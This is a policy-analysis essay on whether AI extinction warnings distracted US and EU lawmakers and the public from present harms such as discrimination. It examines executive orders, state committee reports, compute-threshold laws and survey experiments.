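The order used softer language for the civil rights tasks. It "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their underwriting models for bias. One reason is that these regulators are independent agencies. The order's definition of "agency" excludes them, and presidents usually make requests of such agencies rather than command them. Federal law also prohibited discrimination in hiring, housing and credit before the order. The order could direct officials to explain how those laws applied to software, but a president cannot create a new right to sue by order.

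Biden did have one way to bind private employers. Presidents can set conditions for companies that hold federal contracts, and these companies employ about one in five American workers, according to *The White House*, a chapter of a 2024 report on AI by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Biden asked the Labor Department only for nonbinding guidance on hiring by contractors. He used an emergency power to get information from AI companies, yet declined to use procurement law against biased or intrusive management software. This is probably the best evidence for the critics in the order. But one innocent explanation is that his lawyers wanted to avoid another legal fight, because courts had recently blocked his attempts to use the same procurement law for a vaccine mandate and a higher minimum wage.

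### The budget office's memo

The strictest rules from the order were about present harms. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, to set terms for the government's own use of AI. Its director, Shalanda Young, issued them on March 28, 2024, in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Agencies had until December 1 of that year to bring any AI that affected people's rights or safety up to a minimum standard, or stop using it.

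To meet the standard, an agency first had to write an assessment of what the AI was for, whom it might hurt and whether the data behind it was suitable. It had to test the system in conditions close to real use and have someone who hadn't helped build the system review the results. It then had to monitor the system continuously and have a human review it at least once a year. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The Center for American Progress lists further practices in the memo, such as reducing algorithmic bias, consulting the groups affected and letting people opt out where practicable.

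The memo named 28 purposes for which officials had to presume that AI affected rights or safety. They included hiring, pay, promotion, firing and workplace surveillance. Young also referred agencies to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* for additional practices. The *Blueprint* was not binding in 2022, but eighteen months later federal agencies had to follow much of what it recommended. This was after the open letters about extinction, the Bletchley Park summit and the arrival of Horizon's fellows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials had lost interest in present harms.

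The memo had large gaps. It didn't apply to AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would get in the way of critical operations. Most importantly, the memo covered only AI that federal agencies used, so it didn't restrict how a private landlord or warehouse operator used AI.

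| | Reporting rules for large models | Memo M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | AI developers and owners of large clusters | Federal agencies |
| What set off the duty | Computing power | Effect on people's rights or safety |
| What they had to do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Assess, test, monitor and fix the AI |
| If the AI was unsafe or unfair | No power to stop it | The agency had to stop using it |

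Which column is more impressive depends on whether the reader cares more about reaching private companies or about changing what an AI system does to people. Neither set of rules lasted, because President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office and, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the government has since rescinded the memo.

### The Senate's forums and roadmap

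Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. The first was introductory, and the other eight covered innovation; the workforce; high-impact uses of AI in areas like health care and finance; elections and democracy; privacy and liability; transparency and copyright; the risks of advanced AI; and national security. Five of those eight were mainly about subjects the critics feared Congress would neglect, and one was mainly about catastrophic risk.

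The list of session themes is a poor measure of what senators took away, because the introductory session, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg in the room, drew far more attention than the later one on privacy. But Schumer and his three colleagues chose the themes while each of those colleagues had a Horizon fellow in the office, and a person obsessed with extinction would have chosen different ones.

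In the roadmap they published in May 2024, by contrast, the four senators made no specific proposals on bias and were vague about catastrophic risk. They encouraged work on when the government should require testing before a model's release, and wanted a better definition of artificial general intelligence and an estimate of how likely and how dangerous it was. They were most specific about funding, endorsing at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, a figure that came from a national security commission Eric Schmidt had chaired.

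The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups replied within days with what they called a shadow report. They mainly complained that the senators had given in to the industry by listening to its executives in closed meetings and then proposing to subsidize it while putting off regulation. If these groups thought extinction talk had lost them the section on bias, they had every reason to say so, but they mostly blamed the companies.

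### What state committees worried about

State governments make a rough comparison group. Horizon places its fellows in federal offices and Washington think tanks, so a state legislature studying AI in 2024 was much less likely to have an aide paid by AI safety philanthropy. If such aides are the reason AI takeover is on the agenda, it should be missing from what the states wrote.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched for official AI committees in all 50 states and found 31, of which 18 had published a report. Legislatures or governors set up 17 of those 18 in 2023 or 2024, when warnings about extinction were widely reported in the news. The researchers recorded every risk that each report mentioned, however briefly, and sorted them into the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 publications. They then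 compared the share of state reports that mentioned each kind of risk with the share of the publications that did.

| Risk | State reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
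| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Migineishvili and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of documents differed overall in how they spread their mentions over the categories. The test compares the observed number of mentions in each category with the number expected if both sets had the same proportions. The statistic was 40.04, and a value at least that high would occur about 1.5% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.015).

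The test is less reliable for individual categories. The researchers flagged five of the 24 categories for differing from the expected number by more than 1.28 standard units, but that cutoff is loose enough to flag up to five by chance. The result for AI pursuing its own goals doesn't depend on the cutoff. If each state report had had a 48% chance of mentioning the subject, the chance of all 18 leaving it out would be 0.52^18, or about 1 in 130,000.

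The literature is an odd basis for comparison. Migineishvili and colleagues describe it as coming from human-computer interaction (the study of how people use technology) and neighboring fields. But the catalog draws on publications that set out to classify AI's risks, and someone writing a complete list will include AI takeover even if they think it unlikely. So the 48% doesn't mean that half of researchers consider takeover a priority. The zero for the states is more informative than the gap between the states and the literature.

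That zero fits the critics' account of where the subject comes from, but it also fits a simpler explanation. States run schools and police forces and regulate insurance markets, and they have no army or nuclear arsenal, so a state committee would probably have concentrated on hiring software and student data whoever was advising it.

The comparison is more useful for testing whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms in Washington. Committees that ignored extinction did no better work, though one might expect them to if crowding out were the problem, since they should have had more room for present harms. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each of the 18 reports discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion, so an area could score at most 36 for each. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for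 risks, health scored 23 and 17, and no report mentioned risks in agriculture. Many of the recommendations called for more study or another committee. Vermont's committee, the one that predates ChatGPT, advised against any new state regulation.

The reports also rarely mentioned some of the critics' themes. Only 16% mentioned the concentration of power, compared with 41% of the literature, and 11% mentioned the devaluation of human work, compared with 35%. People worried about extinction had not pushed those subjects out. The researchers point to who took part. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and 3 from civic groups. Critics had made a similar complaint about Bletchley Park, but in New Jersey companies got most of the places without relying on warnings of extinction.

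Some states later passed AI laws anyway. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of more than 131 state AI laws by 2024, up from one in 2016. They also cite research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

### Laws triggered by computing power and laws triggered by use

The critics also object to the compute thresholds that safety philanthropy favors, which cover a handful of giant models but miss the cheap program that rejects a job applicant. By December 2026, rules with compute thresholds had on the whole fared better than rules about discrimination, work and surveillance, as would be expected if the safety side had swayed lawmaking.

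| Law | What triggers it | Where it stands | Who wanted it stopped, delayed or cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capitalists |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Technology trade groups |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Technology companies; the governor negotiated cuts |
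| EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 operations | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Dozens of large European companies |
| Colorado's AI Act | Use in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like | Delayed in 2025, then replaced in May 2026 by a narrower law due in January 2027 | Business groups and the governor |
| EU duties for "high-risk" systems | Use in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Put off from August 2026 to December 2027 | Companies, some national governments and the European Commission |

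The safety side added something lasting to the law. Bills in California and New York adopted the figure of 10^26 from RAND's testimony and Biden's order, and it remained in use after the order ended. The Congressional Research Service describes a later federal order that creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them but does not require licensing.

By contrast, Colorado's law, as signed in May 2024, would have required companies that make or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They first delayed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a law that relies more on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results.

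The contrast was even sharper in California in the autumn of 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill within about two weeks. Unions had sponsored the vetoed bill to stop employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire people. But when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, his reasoning was nearly the reverse of what the critics feared. He objected that the bill singled out the biggest models and ignored whether an AI system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

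The pattern the critics would predict exists, but their explanation for it is less convincing. The companies, trade groups, governors and Commission in the last column of the table weakened the laws on discrimination and work, and they are not from the safety side. Many of the same companies had also fought the compute rules.

What each law required, and of whom, helps explain how it fared. SB 53 applies to a few very large developers, who must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Colorado's original law would have applied to banks, hospitals, landlords and employers across the state, nearly all of which had a trade association. Demanding compute rules also fared badly. SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general sue developers whose models caused mass casualties or enormous damage, failed. SB 53, its successor, kept the disclosure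 requirements and dropped most of the liability. In New York, the governor obtained much lower fines and a text closer to California's. Colorado's replacement law also moved from a duty to prevent harm toward a duty to inform.

One exception is an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in employment, which took effect on schedule in January 2026. The law was short and amended the state's existing human rights act, so it may have attracted less opposition.

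Europe is the hardest case for this explanation because the same law imposes demanding duties for both the largest models and high-risk systems. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties, but they got a delay only for the high-risk ones. The Commission justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. It was also under pressure from governments that wanted lighter rules to help growth. Missing standards didn't delay the rules for large models, however, because the Commission had arranged for experts to write a code of practice that companies could follow in the meantime. Nobody arranged one for hiring software, which a critic can fairly call a choice of priorities.

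### Fundamental rights in the EU's code of practice

The code is the clearest case of present harms being downgraded in an official text. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, which the Act defines to include harm to fundamental rights. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

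Early drafts of the code put large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that every signatory would have to assess. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved it to a second list of risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that this made protection of fundamental rights optional, and digital rights groups said the same. The final code, from July 2025, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they decide for themselves whether any of those risks is serious enough to need the full assessment.

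Independent experts appointed by the Commission made the change. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, who had run the session on society at Bletchley Park, chaired another. One of her group's vice-chairs came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with Open Philanthropy funding. The safety side was therefore well represented among the experts. No one has publicly shown who argued for moving discrimination, and AI companies had been lobbying for months for a shorter list of compulsory risks.

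The drafters' choice is defensible. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, but a small, crude model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a large one can. On this view, discrimination belongs under the high-risk duties, which apply to hiring software of any size. The British government had similarly defended the narrow agenda at Bletchley Park by saying that others were dealing with bias. The argument was reasonable when the code came out, because the high-risk duties were only a year away, but the EU has since postponed them. Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. However, the AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of the largest models to assess the risk of losing control of them, and it will not require sellers of hiring software to check their data for bias until December 2027.

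## What experiments show about whether one AI worry crowds out another

Laws and executive orders show what governments did after 2023, but not what they would have done without warnings about extinction. In an experiment, researchers can choose at random who hears a warning, so the people who don't hear it show roughly how the others would have behaved without it. Nobody has run an experiment like this on congressional offices and their AI fellows, but researchers have run related ones on ordinary readers, state legislators and people choosing between campaign messages.

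### Extinction headlines and the public

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online surveys in 2024: one of 3,000 Americans in February, one of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and one of 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

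Most participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

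Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first survey asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question, which they call the capability question, mixed up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. So the second survey asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact if the problem occurred. The third asked all three questions.

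The existential-risk headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. Compared with the control group, ratings of present harms moved like this:

| Survey and question | Scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval | P value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
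| First, capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 at the widest | below 0.005 |
| Second, likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 | 0.37 |
| Second, impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 at the widest | 0.051 |
| Third, capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Third, capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | 0.56 |
| Third, likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | 0.71 |
| Third, impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | 0.67 |

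Six of the seven changes are increases, rather than the decreases that distraction would cause, but most are too small to distinguish from chance. In the third survey, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated both kinds of harm about equally bad if they happened.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second survey. After reading about extinction, people thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, which is quite close to what the critics had predicted. The fall is clearly different from zero until Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by luck alone. The correction raises the P value to 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Correcting is normally cautious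 because it guards against reporting effects that don't exist, but it is less cautious when the conclusion is that there is no effect, because it makes that conclusion easier to reach.

A better reason to doubt the fall is that the third survey, which used the same question with more people, found a small rise. The two results are 0.53 points apart. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 90 tries, so something else may have differed between the surveys. Half the second survey's participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen example of a present harm instead of all of them.

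### How small a drop the surveys could have caught

The intervals in the table are calculated from the published effects and their uncorrected P values. For impact in the third survey, the effect is 0.11 points and the P value is 0.45, so the effect is about 0.755 standard errors from zero. (A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.) One standard error is therefore 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the effect.

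Researchers commonly say a study can detect an effect if it has an 80% chance of finding it, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error here is 0.146, so the true drop would have to be about 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. The study would probably have missed a true drop of 0.2 points. The correction for multiple tests makes the smallest detectable drop larger than 0.41.

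The third survey suggests that one short reading session is unlikely to cause a big drop in public concern. It doesn't rule out a small drop. Small drops could add up for someone who reads about extinction every week, or they could fade by the next morning.

The choice of control group also matters, because the study compares reading about extinction with reading nothing, while a newspaper that runs an extinction story may leave out one about biased software. Measuring that loss would require comparing people who read existential-risk headlines with people who read about present harms. The study included both groups, and Hoes and Gilardi have posted their data, so anyone can make the comparison.

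Some people on the safety side have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

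### From readers to officials

Survey respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, but officials have to choose which ones to spend time on, and the charge is about those choices. In their earlier surveys, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and gave them a petition to sign, which comes a little closer to choosing, but their conclusion about distraction is based on the ratings.

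In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review of research on treating AI as human-like, Freire, Nahon and colleagues count the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals. They rightly separate this from questions about "institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise, and regulatory attention", which they leave open. Those questions cover nearly all of the AI ethics critics' complaints.

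At least in the early years of AI policy, officials mostly didn't follow public concern, so it may have done little to keep present harms on their agenda. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022) compared federal policy documents with what politicians, the media and the public were saying about AI. It found that experts largely drove the agenda, and that the public didn't appear to play a key part in directing attention to AI's social and ethical effects. If that was still true in 2023, Hoes and Gilardi's readers could have stayed as worried as ever about bias without affecting what senators paid attention to.

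Schiff also found that social and ethical questions got a good deal of attention in those documents, but the treatment was partly superficial, with the questions absorbed into worries about innovation and competition with other countries. Those worries, rather than fears of extinction, already competed strongly with present harms for attention before Horizon's first fellows started work.

### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

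The closest experiment on officials dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices to learn what makes a legislator pay attention to an outside group that offers help with AI.

Schiff and Schiff randomly sent each office one of six emails. Some told a story, others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested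 because of a faulty facial recognition match.

Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar on AI that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to matter. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the other kinds. Legislators responded as much to the ethical emails as to the economic ones, whichever party they belonged to.

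Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws responded more. So did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, presumably because they were more likely to have someone available to read the email.

It worries the critics that one unsolicited email from a think tank was enough to make legislators noticeably more likely to look into a subject, and that those with the least experience of AI were among the easiest to reach. A fellow who works in a senator's office for a year, and whom the senator already trusts, should have far more influence than an email. The legislators also gave about as much attention to an anecdote as to expert information, which is a problem for anyone who defends outside advisers as suppliers of neutral expertise.

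But the emails about ethics did just as well as the others. In 2021 at least, legislators weren't particularly resistant to hearing about wrongful arrests, and a civil rights group could have reached them as easily as anyone else. If the critics had a disadvantage, it came after the first contact, when money for staff starts to matter.

Each office got only one email, and none of the emails was about extinction, so Schiff and Schiff couldn't test whether interest in one AI problem reduces interest in another. To do that, they would have had to send some offices a message about wrongful arrests and others the same message together with one about catastrophe.

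Clicks also don't measure support for a policy. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) tested how state legislators responded to stories about public investment in childcare and found that some stories could lower their support for it.

Adam Zelizer ran an experiment closer to policymaking. He told the Niskanen Center, in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, that he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills, and briefed about 75 legislators in person, each on four bills picked at random. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) found that the briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills. This is good evidence that a knowledgeable visitor can change what a legislator backs, but it doesn't show whether the bills Zelizer left out lost support. Cosponsoring a bill also takes much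 less time than writing one.

### When messages have to compete

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

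Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people picked as most compelling as often as least compelling would score zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So people were more willing to act on a danger they could picture, and weren't put off by catastrophic risk as such.

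The method can't show that an extinction message is useless, because the scores are relative and something has to come last. Three messages are also too few to test a theme very reliably. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a single line about an AI therapist, and without that line the theme averages about zero. The survey predates the AI agent incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

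Still, the result makes it unlikely that extinction risk pushed present harms off the agenda because voters found it more gripping. If they did, the extinction theme should have won here. But the winning themes give the critics only limited support, because there was no theme on biased decisions or surveillance, and inequality, the theme closest to their concerns, was among the weaker ones.

The four researchers behind the test want action on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and the other two work at the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues say they were among those "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they advise against building a popular movement on such warnings. They propose starting with concerns about jobs, children and relationships, and using the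 resulting pressure to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also cover catastrophic risks.

This is almost the reverse of the charge, since the safety side would be drawing attention to present harms. A critic might reasonably dislike serving someone else's cause, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could go wrong if legislators pass an age limit for chatbots and stop there. A group that cares about children mainly as a way to get audits may also lose interest in them once it has the audits.

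### How to test the charge directly

Researchers would have to assign fellows to offices by lottery to find out whether fellows displace work on present harms. Fellows and offices now choose each other, so an office that takes a fellow interested in catastrophic risk may already have been shifting its attention to that subject.

In a trial, a few hundred offices would agree to take a technology fellow if a lottery gave them one. A third would get a fellow who had put catastrophic risk first in an earlier questionnaire, a third would get an equally qualified fellow without that priority, and the rest would wait a year. Afterward, people who didn't know which group each office was in would sort by subject everything the offices had produced, including bills, amendments, letters, hearing questions and internal memos. They would also need time records, because an office can work on a bill for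 months and never introduce it.

The middle group is there because a fellow brings two things into an office, a set of priorities and a pair of hands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the offices produced these amounts of work on average in a year:

| Group | Items on present harms | Items on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| No fellow | 6 | 1 |
| Fellow with no special priority | 8 | 2 |
| Fellow who puts catastrophe first | 7 | 5 |

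With the catastrophe-minded fellow, the office has seven items on present harms. That is one more than it would have with no fellow, so displacement is 6 − 7 = −1, and one fewer than with the other fellow, so displacement is 8 − 7 = 1. Which comparison matters depends on whether the office would have found another fellow if Open Philanthropy had not paid for this one.

Researchers have already used most of the methods needed to test whether one AI worry crowds out another among legislators. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a program that matched researchers on children and young people with congressional offices, first in a pilot with ten offices and later in a randomized trial that measured the use of research in legislation. In another trial, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, researchers emailed state legislative offices up to 75 summaries of evidence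 over 13 months and tracked how often the legislators used research in public statements. Neither dealt with AI, but researchers could use the same tracking to sort statements by AI problem.

It would be hard to make the trial large enough. If the number of items on present harms varied between offices with a standard deviation of 4, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one item would require 2 × (2.8 × 4 / 1)², or about 250 offices in each group. Three groups would need 750 offices, and Congress has 535 voting members. Using each office's record from the year before could perhaps halve the number, but the trial would still need about 250 fellows, and Horizon has little more than a hundred fellows and alumni in total. With 28 offices in each group, the trial could detect only a difference of three items or more, and three items is half of what an office without a fellow produces in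 the example.

State legislatures have enough members for a proper trial, though they have less to do with bioweapons or the largest AI models. In Washington, it would be more practical to let fellows and offices choose each other and randomize only Horizon's introductions. If an introduction raised an office's chance of hosting a fellow by 20 percentage points, and offices that got an introduction produced an average of 0.2 fewer items on present harms than those that didn't, each fellow would account for a loss of 0.2 / 0.2, or one item. This estimate assumes that introductions affect output only through hosting, and the design needs many more offices to give a clear answer.

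Fellows would also influence offices that didn't host them. Zelizer found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed shifted their positions too, and Senate staff often share drafts with other offices. If the comparison offices also moved toward catastrophic risk, the trial would understate the fellows' effect.

Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress as a whole would take up AI once and then move on. Even a very large trial would not measure this scarcest kind of attention, because the hundreds of offices that researchers can compare all share the same floor schedule and majority leader.

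## Searches, news coverage and grants over time

Until someone runs such a trial, researchers have to rely on existing records. If warnings of extinction drew attention or money away from present harms after the spring of 2023, search traffic, news stories, grants and opinion polls might show signs of it.

For most of 2023, critics and defenders made their claims without checking those records. Late that year, an AI governance researcher was apparently the first to try to test the distraction claim with data. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to the safety side than to the critics, found some reason to think that the warnings had not so far reduced attention to present harms or funding for work on them.

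### What people searched for

The Google search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics: four subjects, five prominent critics and five organizations that work mainly on present harms.

Simply comparing searches about extinction with searches about bias would be misleading, because any big AI story can raise both. The researcher therefore assumed a causal model in which general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk and also interest in each of the 14 topics. Interest in existential risk may then have a further effect of its own. A model like this can be written as:

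interest in the topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + everything else

Each kind of interest is measured in standard deviations, the typical size of its ups and downs. The critics would expect b to be negative. These are half of the results:

| Topic | Estimate of b | 95% interval | Change in searches after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
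| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 | −0.38 to +0.10 | +0.3 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to +0.35 | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.3 is fairly small, enough to move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. For ten of the 14 topics, the effect can't be distinguished from zero.

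Of the other four effects, the two negative ones are on subjects (copyright and AI ethics), and the two positive ones are on an organization (the Algorithmic Justice League) and a person (Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google). Reporters covering the extinction warnings often wanted a critic's reply, which could have led readers to look up Bender without making them more curious about copyright. The effects on subjects matter more because the critics fear that their subjects will lose attention, and Raji had named copyright among those lawmakers would neglect. But the effect on algorithmic bias, which is closer to the center of the critics' work, leans positive.

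Searches for copyright were still 1.3 standard deviations higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. If the model is right, they would have risen further without the interest in extinction.

### Why the estimates could be wrong in either direction

The researcher admitted that the model was probably missing some common causes. This makes the results weak evidence, because a missing common cause can make a positive or negative effect appear where none exists.

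If a television program about AI's dangers featured both an extinction warning and the Algorithmic Justice League, viewers would look up both, and the two kinds of searches would rise together even though neither caused the other. School calendars could make searches move in opposite directions. Students look up copyright and AI ethics for their coursework, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction on May 30, when many of them were finishing for the summer. Searches about extinction would then rise as searches for coursework fell.

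Suppose that interest in existential risk has no effect on interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, but that a hidden cause raises interest in existential risk by 0.5 standard deviations and interest in the League by 0.6, after allowing for general interest in AI. The estimate of b would then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the hidden cause lowered interest in the League by 0.6 instead, the estimate would be −0.3. These are the sizes of the estimated effects on the Algorithmic Justice League and on copyright.

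As a check, the researcher tested whether interest in existential risk raised searches for people known for warning about it. It mostly did, with effects of 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in Time magazine that March for AI development to be shut down. But it is hard to believe that interest in existential risk raises searches for Bender, who rejects the idea, four times as much as searches for Yudkowsky. The estimates probably reflect something else, such as which experts reporters were quoting.

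The researcher also counted the critics' Twitter followers. The critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the coverage of extinction risk as before, and Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had sudden jumps. This is good evidence that the warnings didn't silence the critics. It's weaker evidence about public attention to the issues they work on, because someone who follows Whittaker for her attacks on claims of AI doom may never read what she writes about surveillance.

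### The comparison with climate change

Defenders of extinction warnings sometimes point to environmentalism, where hardly anyone complains that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. They argue that people who worry about different dangers from AI should be able to tolerate each other.

The researcher didn't find this very convincing, even though it helped the safety side. Few environmentalists care only about current damage, and those few complain that climate change takes all the attention. In AI, many people care about present harms and think extinction is a fantasy, so more people object.

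Perhaps environmentalists should complain more that climate change distracts from air pollution. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and cutting it almost immediately helps the people who pay for the cuts, yet climate change gets more international attention. One answer is that rich countries mostly took up climate change after they had air pollution under control. Air pollution's share of deaths has also fallen over three decades, though not in poorer countries. But it might have fallen faster if nobody had been worrying about the climate. The AI dispute is so hard to settle for the same reason, since we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had been worrying about catastrophic risk.

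### What newspapers covered

The best count of news coverage comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used 41 AI-related keywords to find English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then kept those from national news outlets that had a political-bias rating. Paywalls and dead links prevented them from reading most of these, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

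They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out articles that described effects of AI and summarize every harm mentioned. It summarized 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
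| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article can count in more than one row. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, each nearly twice the figure for existential risk. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter. Right-wing outlets wrote about existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%.

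GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-sorted harms into a plainly wrong category, and Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their 12 categories because it handled them too badly. The existential row also omits some catastrophic risks, because instructions for building biological weapons count as unsafe content. But even if every article on unsafe content were about weapons, the two rows together would total at most 15.5%.

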